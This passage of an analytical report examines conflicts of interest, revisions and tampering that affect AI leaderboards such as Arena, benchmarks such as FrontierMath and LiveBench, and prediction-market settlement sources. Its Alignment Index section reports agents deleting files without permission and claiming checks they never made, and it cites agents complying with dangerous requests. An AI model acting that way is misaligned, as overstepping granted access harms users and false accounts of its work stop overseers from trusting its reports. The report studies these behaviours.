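As a rough calculation, suppose one customer accounts for $10 million of the $100 million (an invented share) and threatens to leave unless Arena does it a favour. Refusing would cost Arena $10 million a year. Agreeing could cost it the whole $100 million if the favour became known and every customer left. On those numbers, Arena would lose less on average by refusing whenever the chance of exposure is above 10%.

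The chance of exposure is probably well above that for an altered score, because several employees would have to know, rivals watch the ranking closely, and the published votes would have to be consistent with the score. The chance is much lower for a slightly higher sampling rate or a few more test slots, and exposure would also do less damage. Companies had been testing variants privately for some time before Singh and colleagues documented the scale of the practice, and Arena's reputation survived well enough for its revenue to grow.

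The argument from reputation is weakest for rules that suit all the large customers. OpenAI and Google would each object if Arena favoured the other, but neither has a reason to object to unlimited private testing, since both can afford it. The practice disadvantages small developers and universities, but Arena would lose little revenue if they left. This can happen without anyone at Arena acting in bad faith. Arena allowed private testing before it sold anything, and the audit suggests that the problems may have grown out of successive concessions to large developers. But now that Arena depends on those developers for its income, it will find the concessions harder to take back, which is how capture usually works. Credit rating agencies, which are paid by the issuers they rate, long relied on the same argument.

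The rankings don't show obvious favouritism. Anthropic, which is not among the four customers named above, held the first three places on the Coding Index in November. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic may also be a customer, and its models may have been too far ahead for a small bias towards customers to change the order.

### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions of agents working for real users. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations of models did better than older ones. Even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not made. By late November, alignment had become a standing category on Arena's site.

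This now makes Arena a possible resolution source for claims about AI safety, such as the opening example about unauthorised actions, as well as claims about popularity. The sessions come from Agent Mode, where people on Arena's site give an agent whole tasks, such as writing code or a financial analysis. One strength of using real tasks is that developers can't know them in advance. But the users chose a free testing site, and they may trust it with different files than they would give an agent at work. The index also covers fewer sessions than the 128,244 that Arena recorded in Agent Mode in one seven-day period, so the result may depend on how Arena chose them.

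Agent Arena, the wider ranking of agents that Arena launched in June, uses measured outcomes rather than votes between two answers. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and estimates how much better or worse the outcome is than it would be with a baseline mix of models. At launch, Arena measured five outcomes, including whether the user marked the task as a success, whether the agent accepted corrections, and whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist. Random assignment is a sound way to compare models because it doesn't favor any developer's model with easier tasks.

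It also makes the score relative. If a model succeeds in 80% of sessions and the baseline is 70%, its effect is +10 points. If the other models improve and the baseline rises to 75%, the effect falls to +5 even though the model behaves as before. A forecaster could use an alignment score built this way to identify the safest model, but not to determine whether any model oversteps in fewer than 1% of sessions. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, and it updated its signals and definitions on 18 November, less than six weeks after it introduced the index. A contract that relies on the index would need to specify a date and a version of the method.

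Outsiders can check much of the older ranking by votes. Arena published its ranking software in December 2025 and the full history of its leaderboards in April 2026, and it has logged changes of method since July 2025. Anyone can look up which model ranked first on a given day and use that record to settle a claim. Arena releases only a fraction of the votes, though it says that anyone can audit the ranking with its public data. Outsiders can therefore confirm that the software works as described, but they can't fully recompute the published scores. The scores of variants that companies tested and dropped also remain private.

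For the Alignment Index, the most important missing fact is who decides that an action was unauthorised. Arena's published methodology for Agent Arena defines success, praise and tool errors, but Arena does not say there whether a person or an AI model labels a deleted file as "without permission". The user might have asked for the deletion 20 messages earlier, or might not have noticed it. People would need 7,500 hours to read all 90,000 sessions at five minutes each, so AI models probably do most of the labelling. Arena found in September that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans prefer those answers. A judge looking for deleted files may be less partial than the judges in that study, who were choosing between answers. But if the judge comes from one of the ranked companies, readers should know which one.

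Arena was more open about this in its first agent safety ranking, published on 3 December. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 downloadable models, in an environment cut off from the internet. Other AI models judged whether the agent had helped. The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, with rates ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

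The average rises to 28.8% when counted by request instead of by run, because a request counts if the agent complied in any of its five attempts. A contract with a limit of 20% would resolve differently under the two counts. In 29.5% of cases, an agent eventually refused but had already taken a step towards the task, so whoever writes the criteria must also decide how to count these cases.

Arena called this ranking a preview and plans to test closed models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, in the same way. Starting with downloadable models may have been the practical choice, since they can run without an internet connection. It also meant that the first results included no poor scores for the closed models that Arena's largest customers sell. Andreessen Horowitz, which Arena lists among the backers of its $150 million funding round, also led a large investment in Thinking Machines in 2025.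 Nothing suggests that this affected Inkling's score, but outsiders cannot yet check the labels behind it. Arena could make that possible by naming the judge models, publishing their instructions, and releasing a few hundred labelled sessions from users who agree to share them.

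## FrontierMath and other benchmarks that changed while forecasts depended on them

Most benchmarks, unlike Arena's rankings, are a fixed list of questions with an answer key, and whoever holds the key has an advantage. FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, is the best-documented example. Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI, and OpenAI received most of the answers. People were forecasting its scores before either fact was public, including in the AI Digest survey, which opened in November 2024.

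### OpenAI's money and the answer key

Epoch AI released FrontierMath on 7 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written original problems, each with an answer that a program can check, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch AI kept the problems unpublished so that developers couldn't train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch AI posted a new version of its paper, the first to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

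A LessWrong post of January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many of the mathematicians had not known who was funding the benchmark. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss the problems by email, in case they leaked to AI companies. Some of the mathematicians would not have taken part if they had known an AI company would get their work.

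Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for this before the November release, and OpenAI answered shortly before the o3 announcement.

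Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in the LessWrong discussion and wrote that the organisation should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI didn't name OpenAI because of its contract, but it was free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It told only some of them, so many contributors didn't know.

Epoch AI says in its defence that a test of this quality is expensive and that it had approached several possible funders. One commenter estimated the cost at $400,000 to $2 million. Another thought the benefit of informing the world about AI progress probably outweighed the harm of helping OpenAI.

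### What the access was worth

Besiroglu also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Commenters told him to get it in writing, and one offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. A contributor doubted that a written promise would help much, because an outsider has no obvious way to check whether a company has kept it.

OpenAI could also benefit without training on the problems. Its researchers had the answers, so they could run the test on every small experimental model and keep whatever changes raised the score, while rivals would have to wait for Epoch AI to test a finished model. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is plausible because the mathematicians began writing problems only around September 2024, but the timing is not evidence about later models.

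The holdout set was meant to be an independent check, but it did not yet exist when OpenAI announced o3's score, although Besiroglu had described it as if it were already in use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said that the set was still in development and that Epoch AI "can't vouch for" the o3 result until it had run its own test. Glazer personally believed the score and saw no incentive for OpenAI to lie about internal results. His claim about incentives is hard to accept, because OpenAI had made the score central to a product announcement.

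TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that o3 did worse on Epoch AI's own test, published in April 2025, than OpenAI had said. Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which also records changes to the test, suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger set-up or more computing power. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. A comment from Epoch AI's side under the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says that OpenAI's announcements gave two scores each for o3 and o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI measured o3-mini at 11%. A question about whether an OpenAI model would "score 25% on FrontierMath" could therefore resolve either way, depending on whose test counted.

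Some later results are evidence against leakage. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI again paid for. Epoch AI made two public, gave OpenAI 28 of the other 48 with their solutions, and held back 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once in two runs, and that five of the eight were in the held-back set. GPT-5 Pro therefore solved 25% of the held-back problems, compared with 11% of those OpenAI had been given. Training on the solutions should produce the opposite pattern, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage.

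### Errors in two-fifths of the problems

Epoch AI first estimated from a sample of second reviews that about one problem in 20 contained an error. OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models, according to an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*). Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, and on 11 May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After mathematicians went through the problems, the final count was 42%.

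Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports the results of the revision released on 12 June. In Tiers 1–3, the original and easier part, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed seven, which left 43. If all 19 of those Tier 4 problems had wrong answers in the key, a solver who gave only correct answers could have scored at most 62% on the old version.

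Suppose that a bet depends on whether a model will score above 42% on a 50-problem test. The model solves 20 problems, or 40%, and the bet is lost. The metric owner then removes five flawed problems, all of which the model had failed. It still has 20 correct answers, now out of 45, so its score is 44% and the bet is won. In general, if a model solved k of n problems, and the owner removes m problems of which the model had solved r, the new score is

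$$\frac{k-r}{n-m}$$

The score rises whenever the model did worse on the removed problems than on the whole test. This is usually the case, because a wrong answer key marks correct answers as failures. But if the model had received credit for four of the five removed problems, its score would fall from 20 out of 50, or 40%, to 16 out of 45, or 36%.

The actual revision could have changed a score by more than this. Epoch AI's published results use only the private problems, and the removals reduced the number of private Tier 4 problems from 48 to 41. A model that had solved 20 of the 48, but none of the seven removed, would rise from 42% to 49%, even before anyone reran it on the 12 corrected problems. Corrections can also change scores on tests that cover more than mathematics. When researchers corrected Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert questions, the scores of eight leading models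 rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average.

OpenAI was the only developer that could compare its models' answers with the answer key, so only it could have reported errors selectively to favour its own models. Epoch AI reduced this risk by reviewing the whole set and by using a rival's model alongside OpenAI's.

Smaller changes had already affected scores. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out, and reran only a selection of recent strong models. On 23 January 2026 it fixed two Tier 4 problems, each worth 2.1 points, and adjusted the scores of several models, including GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model. The answer to a question about the best model of 2025 could therefore have changed during January.

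Technical failures also affected scores. When Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4, three of its 48 attempts had failed because of errors in Google's service, and Epoch AI marked them as wrong after at least ten retries each. The score would have been 25% if all three had been correct.

### Saturation

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. On the revised version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, according to henry. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Epoch AI, which had once written that AI might be unable to solve some of these problems for decades, declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models.

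A score of 97.6% is what a model gets for solving 40 of the 41 private problems. Even with a result this clear, the wording of a claim would have mattered:

| Claim about Tier 4 | Resolution in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| One model scores at least 98% | Yes by the rounded figure, no by the exact one |
| One model solves every problem in a single run | No |
| AI has solved every problem at least once | Yes, for the 43 that remain |
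| AI has solved all 50 of the original problems | Disputable, because Epoch AI removed seven |

The rounded figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, which gives "a 98% score".

A newer test, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, has no answer key. It gives models 68 problems in the tradition of the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two and four other models solved none. No sponsor can receive the solutions early, because nobody has them, and a valid proof can't be marked wrong because of an error in an answer key. A mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean could still distort the results, and once someone publishes a proof, later models can learn it.

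### When a scoreboard closes or a developer stops reporting

FrontierMath's owner kept publishing, but Meta closed Papers with Code, a free website with tables of the best published results on thousands of benchmarks, in July 2025. The results were still in the papers, so a forecasting question about "the highest published score" could still be resolved, though somebody would have to search the literature. But a question about "the highest score listed on Papers with Code" at the end of 2025 could no longer be checked on the site, and a snapshot from July would lack later entries.

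In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software-repair tasks that it had helped select in 2024. The company gave two reasons: many of the remaining failures came from faulty tests that rejected correct repairs, and leading models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training. Both are good reasons to distrust a high score or a small difference between models, though they came from a company whose own models were scored on the benchmark.

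Anyone can still run SWE-bench Verified, so a question about whether any model will reach a given score can still resolve. But a question about whether OpenAI will report that score may resolve No however good its models are. The person resolving it could switch to SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended instead, but that test is harder, so the same threshold would mean something different. Annulling the question avoids this problem but discards every forecast made on it. Without a fallback rule agreed in advance, each side will favour whichever option suits its position.

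### Evaluators that sell to the companies they test

Scale AI, which makes SWE-bench Pro, also sells training data to AI developers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) uses Scale AI as its main example of a private evaluator with a conflict of interest. Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models on its own leaderboard with questions that outsiders could not see. Such a firm has a reason to choose questions that suit its clients, and a small developer that isn't a client can't check whether it has done so.

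Bansal and Maini argue that the ranking could be biased even if everyone acts in good faith. If the same experts write training data and later judge answers, they may prefer the models that learned from them. To test this, the researchers used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as stand-ins for the experts of two rival firms. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two trained models against each other on about 800 prompts.

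| Judge | Preferred the GPT-4o-trained model | Preferred the Claude-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 | 489 |

When GPT-4o judged the two models, they were 7 rating points apart. When Claude judged them, the model Claude had taught led by 81 points. The paper reports a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes, divided by different totals, so they can't show which judge was biased. Claude may have favoured the model it taught, or that model may have been better and GPT-4o may have underrated it. The judges were also AI models, not human experts, and Bansal and Maini note that Scale AI's actual rankings showed no such effect. The experiment does show that the choice of judge can decide a close ranking.

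Bansal and Maini accept that public questions leak into training data. The problems in MATH, a widely used benchmark, came from contests available online, and models do noticeably worse on altered versions of the school problems in GSM8K, another benchmark. Bansal and Maini would keep the questions secret, but they propose that evaluators declare their financial ties to developers and that different organisations do the training and the testing. A declaration would have answered most of the FrontierMath contributors' complaint, but it would not have removed the advantage OpenAI had over its rivals from having the answers.

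Epoch AI has other commercial ties to developers. In July 2025 xAI paid it to test Grok 4 and gave it computing credits. Epoch AI says that it signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes every result. Grok 4 scored only 2% on Tier 4, so the payment does not appear to have bought a favourable result. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which audits the quality of AI benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some of those benchmarks compete with Epoch AI's own, so an audit of FrontierMath would be more convincing if another organisation did it.

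## Prediction markets and tampering with the sources they settle on

People also trade on AI rankings and benchmarks. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. The two main platforms are Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that the platforms' combined monthly volume rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion by April 2026. The AI contracts described here are small by comparison, and the best-documented cases of tampering come from contracts on a war, the weather and the price of Bitcoin.

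### Which company has the best AI model?

Polymarket regularly lists contracts on who will have the top AI model on a given date, and settles them using Arena's text ranking. Accrue and Struct, two sites that republish Polymarket's listings, include the rules for three of these contracts (Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* and *Best AI model on May 8?*, and Struct's *Which company has top AI model end of June?*).

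| | December 2025 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wins | A company | A named model | A company |
| Style control | On | Off | On |
| What counts first | Score | Rank | Rank |
| If that is a tie | Alphabetical order of companies | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order of models | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order of companies |
| Time of the check | Noon, US Eastern | Noon, US Eastern | Noon, US Eastern |

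Style control is Arena's adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Suppose that three invented companies have these scores at noon on the last day:

| Company | Score shown, style control on | Unrounded | Score shown, style control off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1,502 | 1,501.6 | 1,489 |
| Birch | 1,502 | 1,502.3 | 1,495 |
| Cedar | 1,498 | 1,498.1 | 1,507 |

Under the December wording, Alder and Birch tie on the score shown, and Alder wins the tie-break because of its name. A holder of Birch contracts could object that the December rules don't say whether to use the rounded figure. Under the June wording, Birch wins. With style control off, Cedar wins under either tie-break.

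The switch from score to rank changes little. When Arena gives several models the same rank because their margins of error overlap, the model with the highest score is always among those in first place, and the score then breaks the tie. The unrounded tie-break does make a difference, but it settles the contract on an almost meaningless gap. A lead of 0.7 points implies that Birch's model would beat Alder's in 50.1% of decided votes. About 200 extra wins for Alder's model would erase that lead, even if the model already had 100,000 votes.

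The May contract raises a different problem because it names models. A trader who expects Anthropic to lead also has to pick the right version, and the rules place "claude-opus-4-6" ahead of "claude-opus-4-6-thinking" if the two are still tied. Any model that Polymarket didn't list when it opened the contract counts as "Other", so a trader can pick the right company and still lose because that company released a new model.

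If Arena's page is down at noon, all three contracts stay open and resolve on the first check after the page returns, by which time the scores may have changed. If the page has gone for good, Polymarket will resolve them using "another resolution source", which it doesn't name. The rules also don't cover scores that Arena has labelled preliminary.

### A benchmark whose sponsor has a model in the ranking

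Kalshi has a contract on the best coding model. Its terms, Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL*, settle it on the "coding average" from LiveBench, a public benchmark that scores answers automatically, and ignore any revision after the contract expires. Polymarket ran a parallel contract for the end of 2025, which broke ties alphabetically, according to Accrue's *Which company will have the best AI model for coding*.

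The company Abacus.AI helps run LiveBench and also competes on it. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, lists Abacus.AI as the employer of its first four authors and as sponsor. On its page *Open-Source Generative AI*, the company says it developed LiveBench and calls the site "our leaderboard". In August 2026 its Smaug-Agentic model was fifth on the coding average with 82.47, according to Sun Media's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 83.94.

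LiveBench's design offers some protection. White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so that developers couldn't train on the whole test, and to publish the new questions a month later. Outsiders can then rerun the models and check the scores. But during that month, whoever prepares the questions has an advantage like the one OpenAI had on FrontierMath. Nothing suggests that Abacus.AI has used it. Smaug-Agentic scored only about one point higher than the model it was adapted from, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which scored 81.45.

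An honest choice of questions could also decide how the contract settles. The version of the test that White and colleagues describe had 78 code-generation questions. If there are still 78 and they make up half of the coding average, each is worth about 0.64 points, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is about three questions.

Kalshi listed nine companies for the contract that closes on 31 December 2026, and Abacus.AI wasn't one of them. If an unlisted company comes first, all nine contracts pay nothing. An eight-member panel cited by Sun Media put the chance of that at 9.5%. Someone who learned of such a result early could profit by betting against all nine, without trading a contract on the winner.

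"Best coding model on LiveBench" would be too loose a description, because LiveBench has a separate category for agentic coding. Smaug-Agentic scored 64.6 in that category in Abacus.AI's own test.

### The edited map of Myrnohrad

In November 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of the month. Traders put $1.3 million into it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. Its resolution source was the online map of the front kept by the Institute for the Study of War, a research organisation in Washington.

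Russian troops had reached the outskirts, but few observers expected the town to fall by 15 November. Shortly before the contract resolved, someone at the institute changed the map to show Russia in control of a key intersection. Polymarket resolved the contract as Yes. Some traders made profits of up to 33,000%, which means they had paid about 0.3 cents for a contract worth $1. By the next morning the advance had disappeared from the map, and Ukrainian forces were still fighting for the town.

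The exact time of the edit is uncertain. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the map showed the capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November (early morning in Washington). The institute dates the edit to the night of 15–16 November, Eastern time. The accounts would agree if 404 Media's time were on the 16th. The date could determine whether a contract with a deadline at the end of the 15th resolves to Yes or No.

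On 17 November the institute apologised in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025). It said the edit was unauthorised and had never been part of that day's assessment. The next day it removed a researcher's name from its website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had dismissed him, but the institute did not confirm this. There is no public proof that whoever made the edit had bet on the contract, though the timing makes an innocent mistake hard to believe.

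The institute had no stake in the bet and had never agreed to settle it. It told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for betting. Its controls were presumably adequate for readers who could wait a day for a correction, but Polymarket's traders could not wait that long.

The map now carries a note while staff are editing it and another once the day's changes are final. Only the final version represents the institute's assessment. A contract that required the second note would have ignored the November edit, which staff removed before the next day's work began. The notes don't protect against a change that an insider gets into the finished map. Some traders suspect this had already happened on 29 October, when the map showed Russian forces holding a railway in Kupiansk just before another contract resolved. Two rival maps showed no such advance, but that could have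 been an honest disagreement, since nobody knows exactly where the front is on a given day.

### A warm evening at a Paris airport

Polymarket's daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris settled on readings from the weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 6 April 2026, after an afternoon of around 18°C, the station's reading suddenly rose to 22°C and then fell back. On 15 April, it reached 18.8°C, dropped to 16.9°C, and then climbed to 21.9°C within 12 minutes. Humidity fell sharply at about the same time, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

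The two days' contracts drew about $1.4 million in bets, and each had more than double the usual volume. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that one user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C on the first day, and that a bet on 22°C won $20,000 on the second. Insurance Journal reports that a trader made more than $21,000 on 15 April by betting that the day's high would not be 18°C.

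A $119 bet that returns $21,398 breaks even if it wins once in 180 attempts, or 0.56% of the time. In the manipulation condition, G is $21,398 and the stake is part of the cost. If travel and equipment cost another $100 and there is no risk of a penalty, tampering breaks even if it raises the chance of winning by 1.0 percentage point. With a 10% risk of a $10,000 penalty, it must raise the chance by 5.7 points. Warming an accessible sensor probably works far more often than that. The $100 and the penalty are invented, but the required chance stays low for any plausible cost because the market had priced an evening spike as almost impossible.

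Members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, noticed the anomalies and alerted Météo-France, the national weather service. So did Ruben Hallali, whose company certifies insurance policies that pay out on the station's readings. Météo-France examined the data, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data-processing system. In late April an investigation was under way and the cause was unconfirmed, though Infoclimat members speculated that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer. Controllers also use the sensor to choose runways and space out aircraft, so tampering could have done much more damage than the bets suggest.

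On 19 April Polymarket moved the contract from the suspect station to Le Bourget, another Paris airport. A contract on the day's maximum temperature is still easy to corrupt, because a few minutes of false readings can decide it. But an error of 5°C lasting 12 minutes would raise a 24-hour average by only 0.04°C.

In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*).

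### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

Polymarket adopted price averaging for its Bitcoin contracts after Dai and colleagues, of Stanford and Singapore Management University, measured what happened without it. From 12 February 2026, the platform offered a new contract every five minutes on whether Bitcoin would end the period at or above its starting price. The contract settled on a single closing price from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. A trader holding the contract could cheat without falsifying that price, by buying or selling enough Bitcoin in the last seconds to move its true price across the starting price.

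The researchers compared trading on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange, before and after the launch. After the launch, the net flow of buy or sell orders in the final ten seconds was about 50% higher relative to the rest of the five minutes. They classified the tenth of periods with the most lopsided finish, about 1,600, as manipulated. The table shows the chance that the less likely side won, grouped by how confident Polymarket's traders were ten seconds before the close.

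| Price of the favourite | Underdog wins, normal periods | Underdog wins, large late orders in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| 60–70 cents | 29.1% | 68.3% |
| 70–80 cents | 17.7% | 54.3% |
| 80–90 cents | 8.7% | 54.4% |
| 90 cents or more | 1.0% | 34.2% |

These rates alone don't prove manipulation, because a burst of orders after real news would also overturn the result. But two other findings suggest that news is unlikely to explain all of it. The rise in late orders was about 3.9 times as large in periods when the contract was near even, where a push is most likely to be profitable. The price also reversed by about a quarter within ten seconds in those periods and by a tenth in the others, whereas a response to news should last. Hedging by professional traders is also a poor explanation, because a contract at 95 cents hardly responds to small moves in Bitcoin,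 so its seller has little to hedge.

The study identifies 821 wallets as likely manipulators and estimates that they made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods. In the same periods, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers, who quote prices to both sides, lost $0.6 million. The profit figure deserves some caution because a wallet had to make at least $2,000 in those periods to qualify, so the group was certain to show a gain. A few hundred of the roughly 243,000 wallets might have qualified through luck, and lucky traders would also roughly break even the rest of the time, as this group did. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an individual wallet could have qualified through luck.

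The rule change provides a better test. The first version of the paper appeared on 30 June, and a month later Polymarket announced that it would settle on an average price. From 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds. If Bitcoin has been $20 below the line for the first 50 seconds of that minute, a manipulator now has to raise it by $120 for the last ten seconds, instead of $20. After the change, the extra late orders in near-even periods disappeared, and large late pushes no longer helped the underdog. News about Bitcoin doesn't depend on how Polymarket settles a contract, so it can't explain why those orders disappeared. Wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods during the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days from 14 August.

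A longer contract also helps. At the close of Polymarket's 15-minute contract, the rise in late orders was only 7%. The paper's model explains why. Orders arrive one at a time, and a share π of them come from traders who know the asset's true value. The rest are random. With an even number n of orders before the final push, the push can decide the contract only if buys and sells have balanced exactly, which has probability

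$$\binom{n}{n/2}\left(\frac{1-\pi^2}{4}\right)^{n/2}$$

If π is 0.4, this falls from 42% after two orders to 10% after ten and 3% after twenty. The manipulator can still push after twenty orders, but by then the price has usually moved too far for one push to matter.

Like the original Bitcoin contract, Polymarket's Arena contracts settle on a single check, made at a time everyone knows in advance. Averaging the scores over the last week of June would make a burst of false votes at noon on the 30th much less useful. But a model released on the 29th could then hardly win, which may not match what a trader understands by "top AI model end of June".

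### Who decides a disputed contract

Kalshi's own staff decide how its contracts resolve, and they had wide discretion over one on the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. Kalshi and Polymarket both offered contracts on who would "perform" in the show, with more than $47.3 million traded on Kalshi and over $10 million on Polymarket, according to the law firm Steptoe. Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics in the background, without a microphone. Polymarket resolved her contract as Yes. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, but it was unclear whether she had sung, so Kalshi used a clause that lets it settle ambiguous cases as it sees fit. It froze trading and paid the last traded price, 74 cents for No and 26 cents for Yes.

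Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes settling at the last price as essentially a refund, but a trader who had bought No at 90 cents lost 16 cents. A trader who had bought Yes on Kalshi for 30 cents and No on Polymarket for 60 cents, expecting one of them to pay $1 whatever happened, would have spent 90 cents and got back 26. Anyone who expects a freeze can also try to move the last price beforehand.

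One Kalshi trader complained to the federal regulator and sought about $3,700. The regulator replied in general terms that the platforms write their own rulebooks.

Polymarket sends disputes to UMA, a separate system governed by the holders of a digital token. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it in time. If challenges continue, the token holders vote, and those who have staked more tokens get more weight. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, which encourages them to vote as they expect others to vote. The answer they expect will usually be the true one, but a large holder can change what the others expect.

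In March 2025 UMA's voters resolved a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Traders had bet about $7 million on it. The voters chose Yes, although the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. One holder reportedly cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket conceded that the result went against its own clarification of the rules but refused refunds. Token holders may also have bets on the contracts they judge, and anonymous accounts make this hard to detect. Kalshi's staff could be biased too, but traders there know which company is responsible.

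### The American rule against contracts that are easy to manipulate

Prediction markets that accept US customers must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. A registered exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", a requirement known as Core Principle 3. In a March 2026 advisory, CFTC staff reminded exchanges that this requirement applies to event contracts and that exchanges are the first line of supervision, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. The staff warned in particular about contracts that depend on "the actions of a single individual or small group", InGame reports.

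In Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC issues new guidance for prediction markets* (2026), lawyers think that the rule, read together with two others, would seem to prohibit contracts on wars and assassinations, because an exchange cannot stop someone from causing the event. The Myrnohrad bet suggests a second reason for concern. It could be won by changing a line on a map, without any troops moving, so a test that considers only who can influence the event would miss the easier way to manipulate the bet.

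In June the CFTC proposed rules on how it would judge whether certain event contracts are in the public interest, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Proposes New Rules For What's Allowed on Prediction Markets* (2026). That question is separate from whether someone can tamper with the source a contract settles on. A contract on the temperature in Paris might be useful to a farmer or an energy company and still depend on a sensor that a stranger can warm.

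In September, the staff took a firmer position on "mention markets", which depend on whether a person will say a certain word or attend an event. They now presume that such contracts are open to manipulation and expect stronger evidence from an exchange that wants to list one (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation*). Randall (2026), in *CFTC flags manipulation risk in prediction market contracts tied to individual conduct*, says the stricter requirement covers a named person's words or actions.

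A contract on whether OpenAI will rate its next model Critical by a given date names a company, so the September advisory may not cover it. But a few executives decide the rating and choose the day of the announcement, so they closely resemble the "small group" in the March warning. An exchange that wanted to list the contract would struggle to explain how it could detect a trade by one of these executives or by someone they had told.

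## Music charts and bestseller lists

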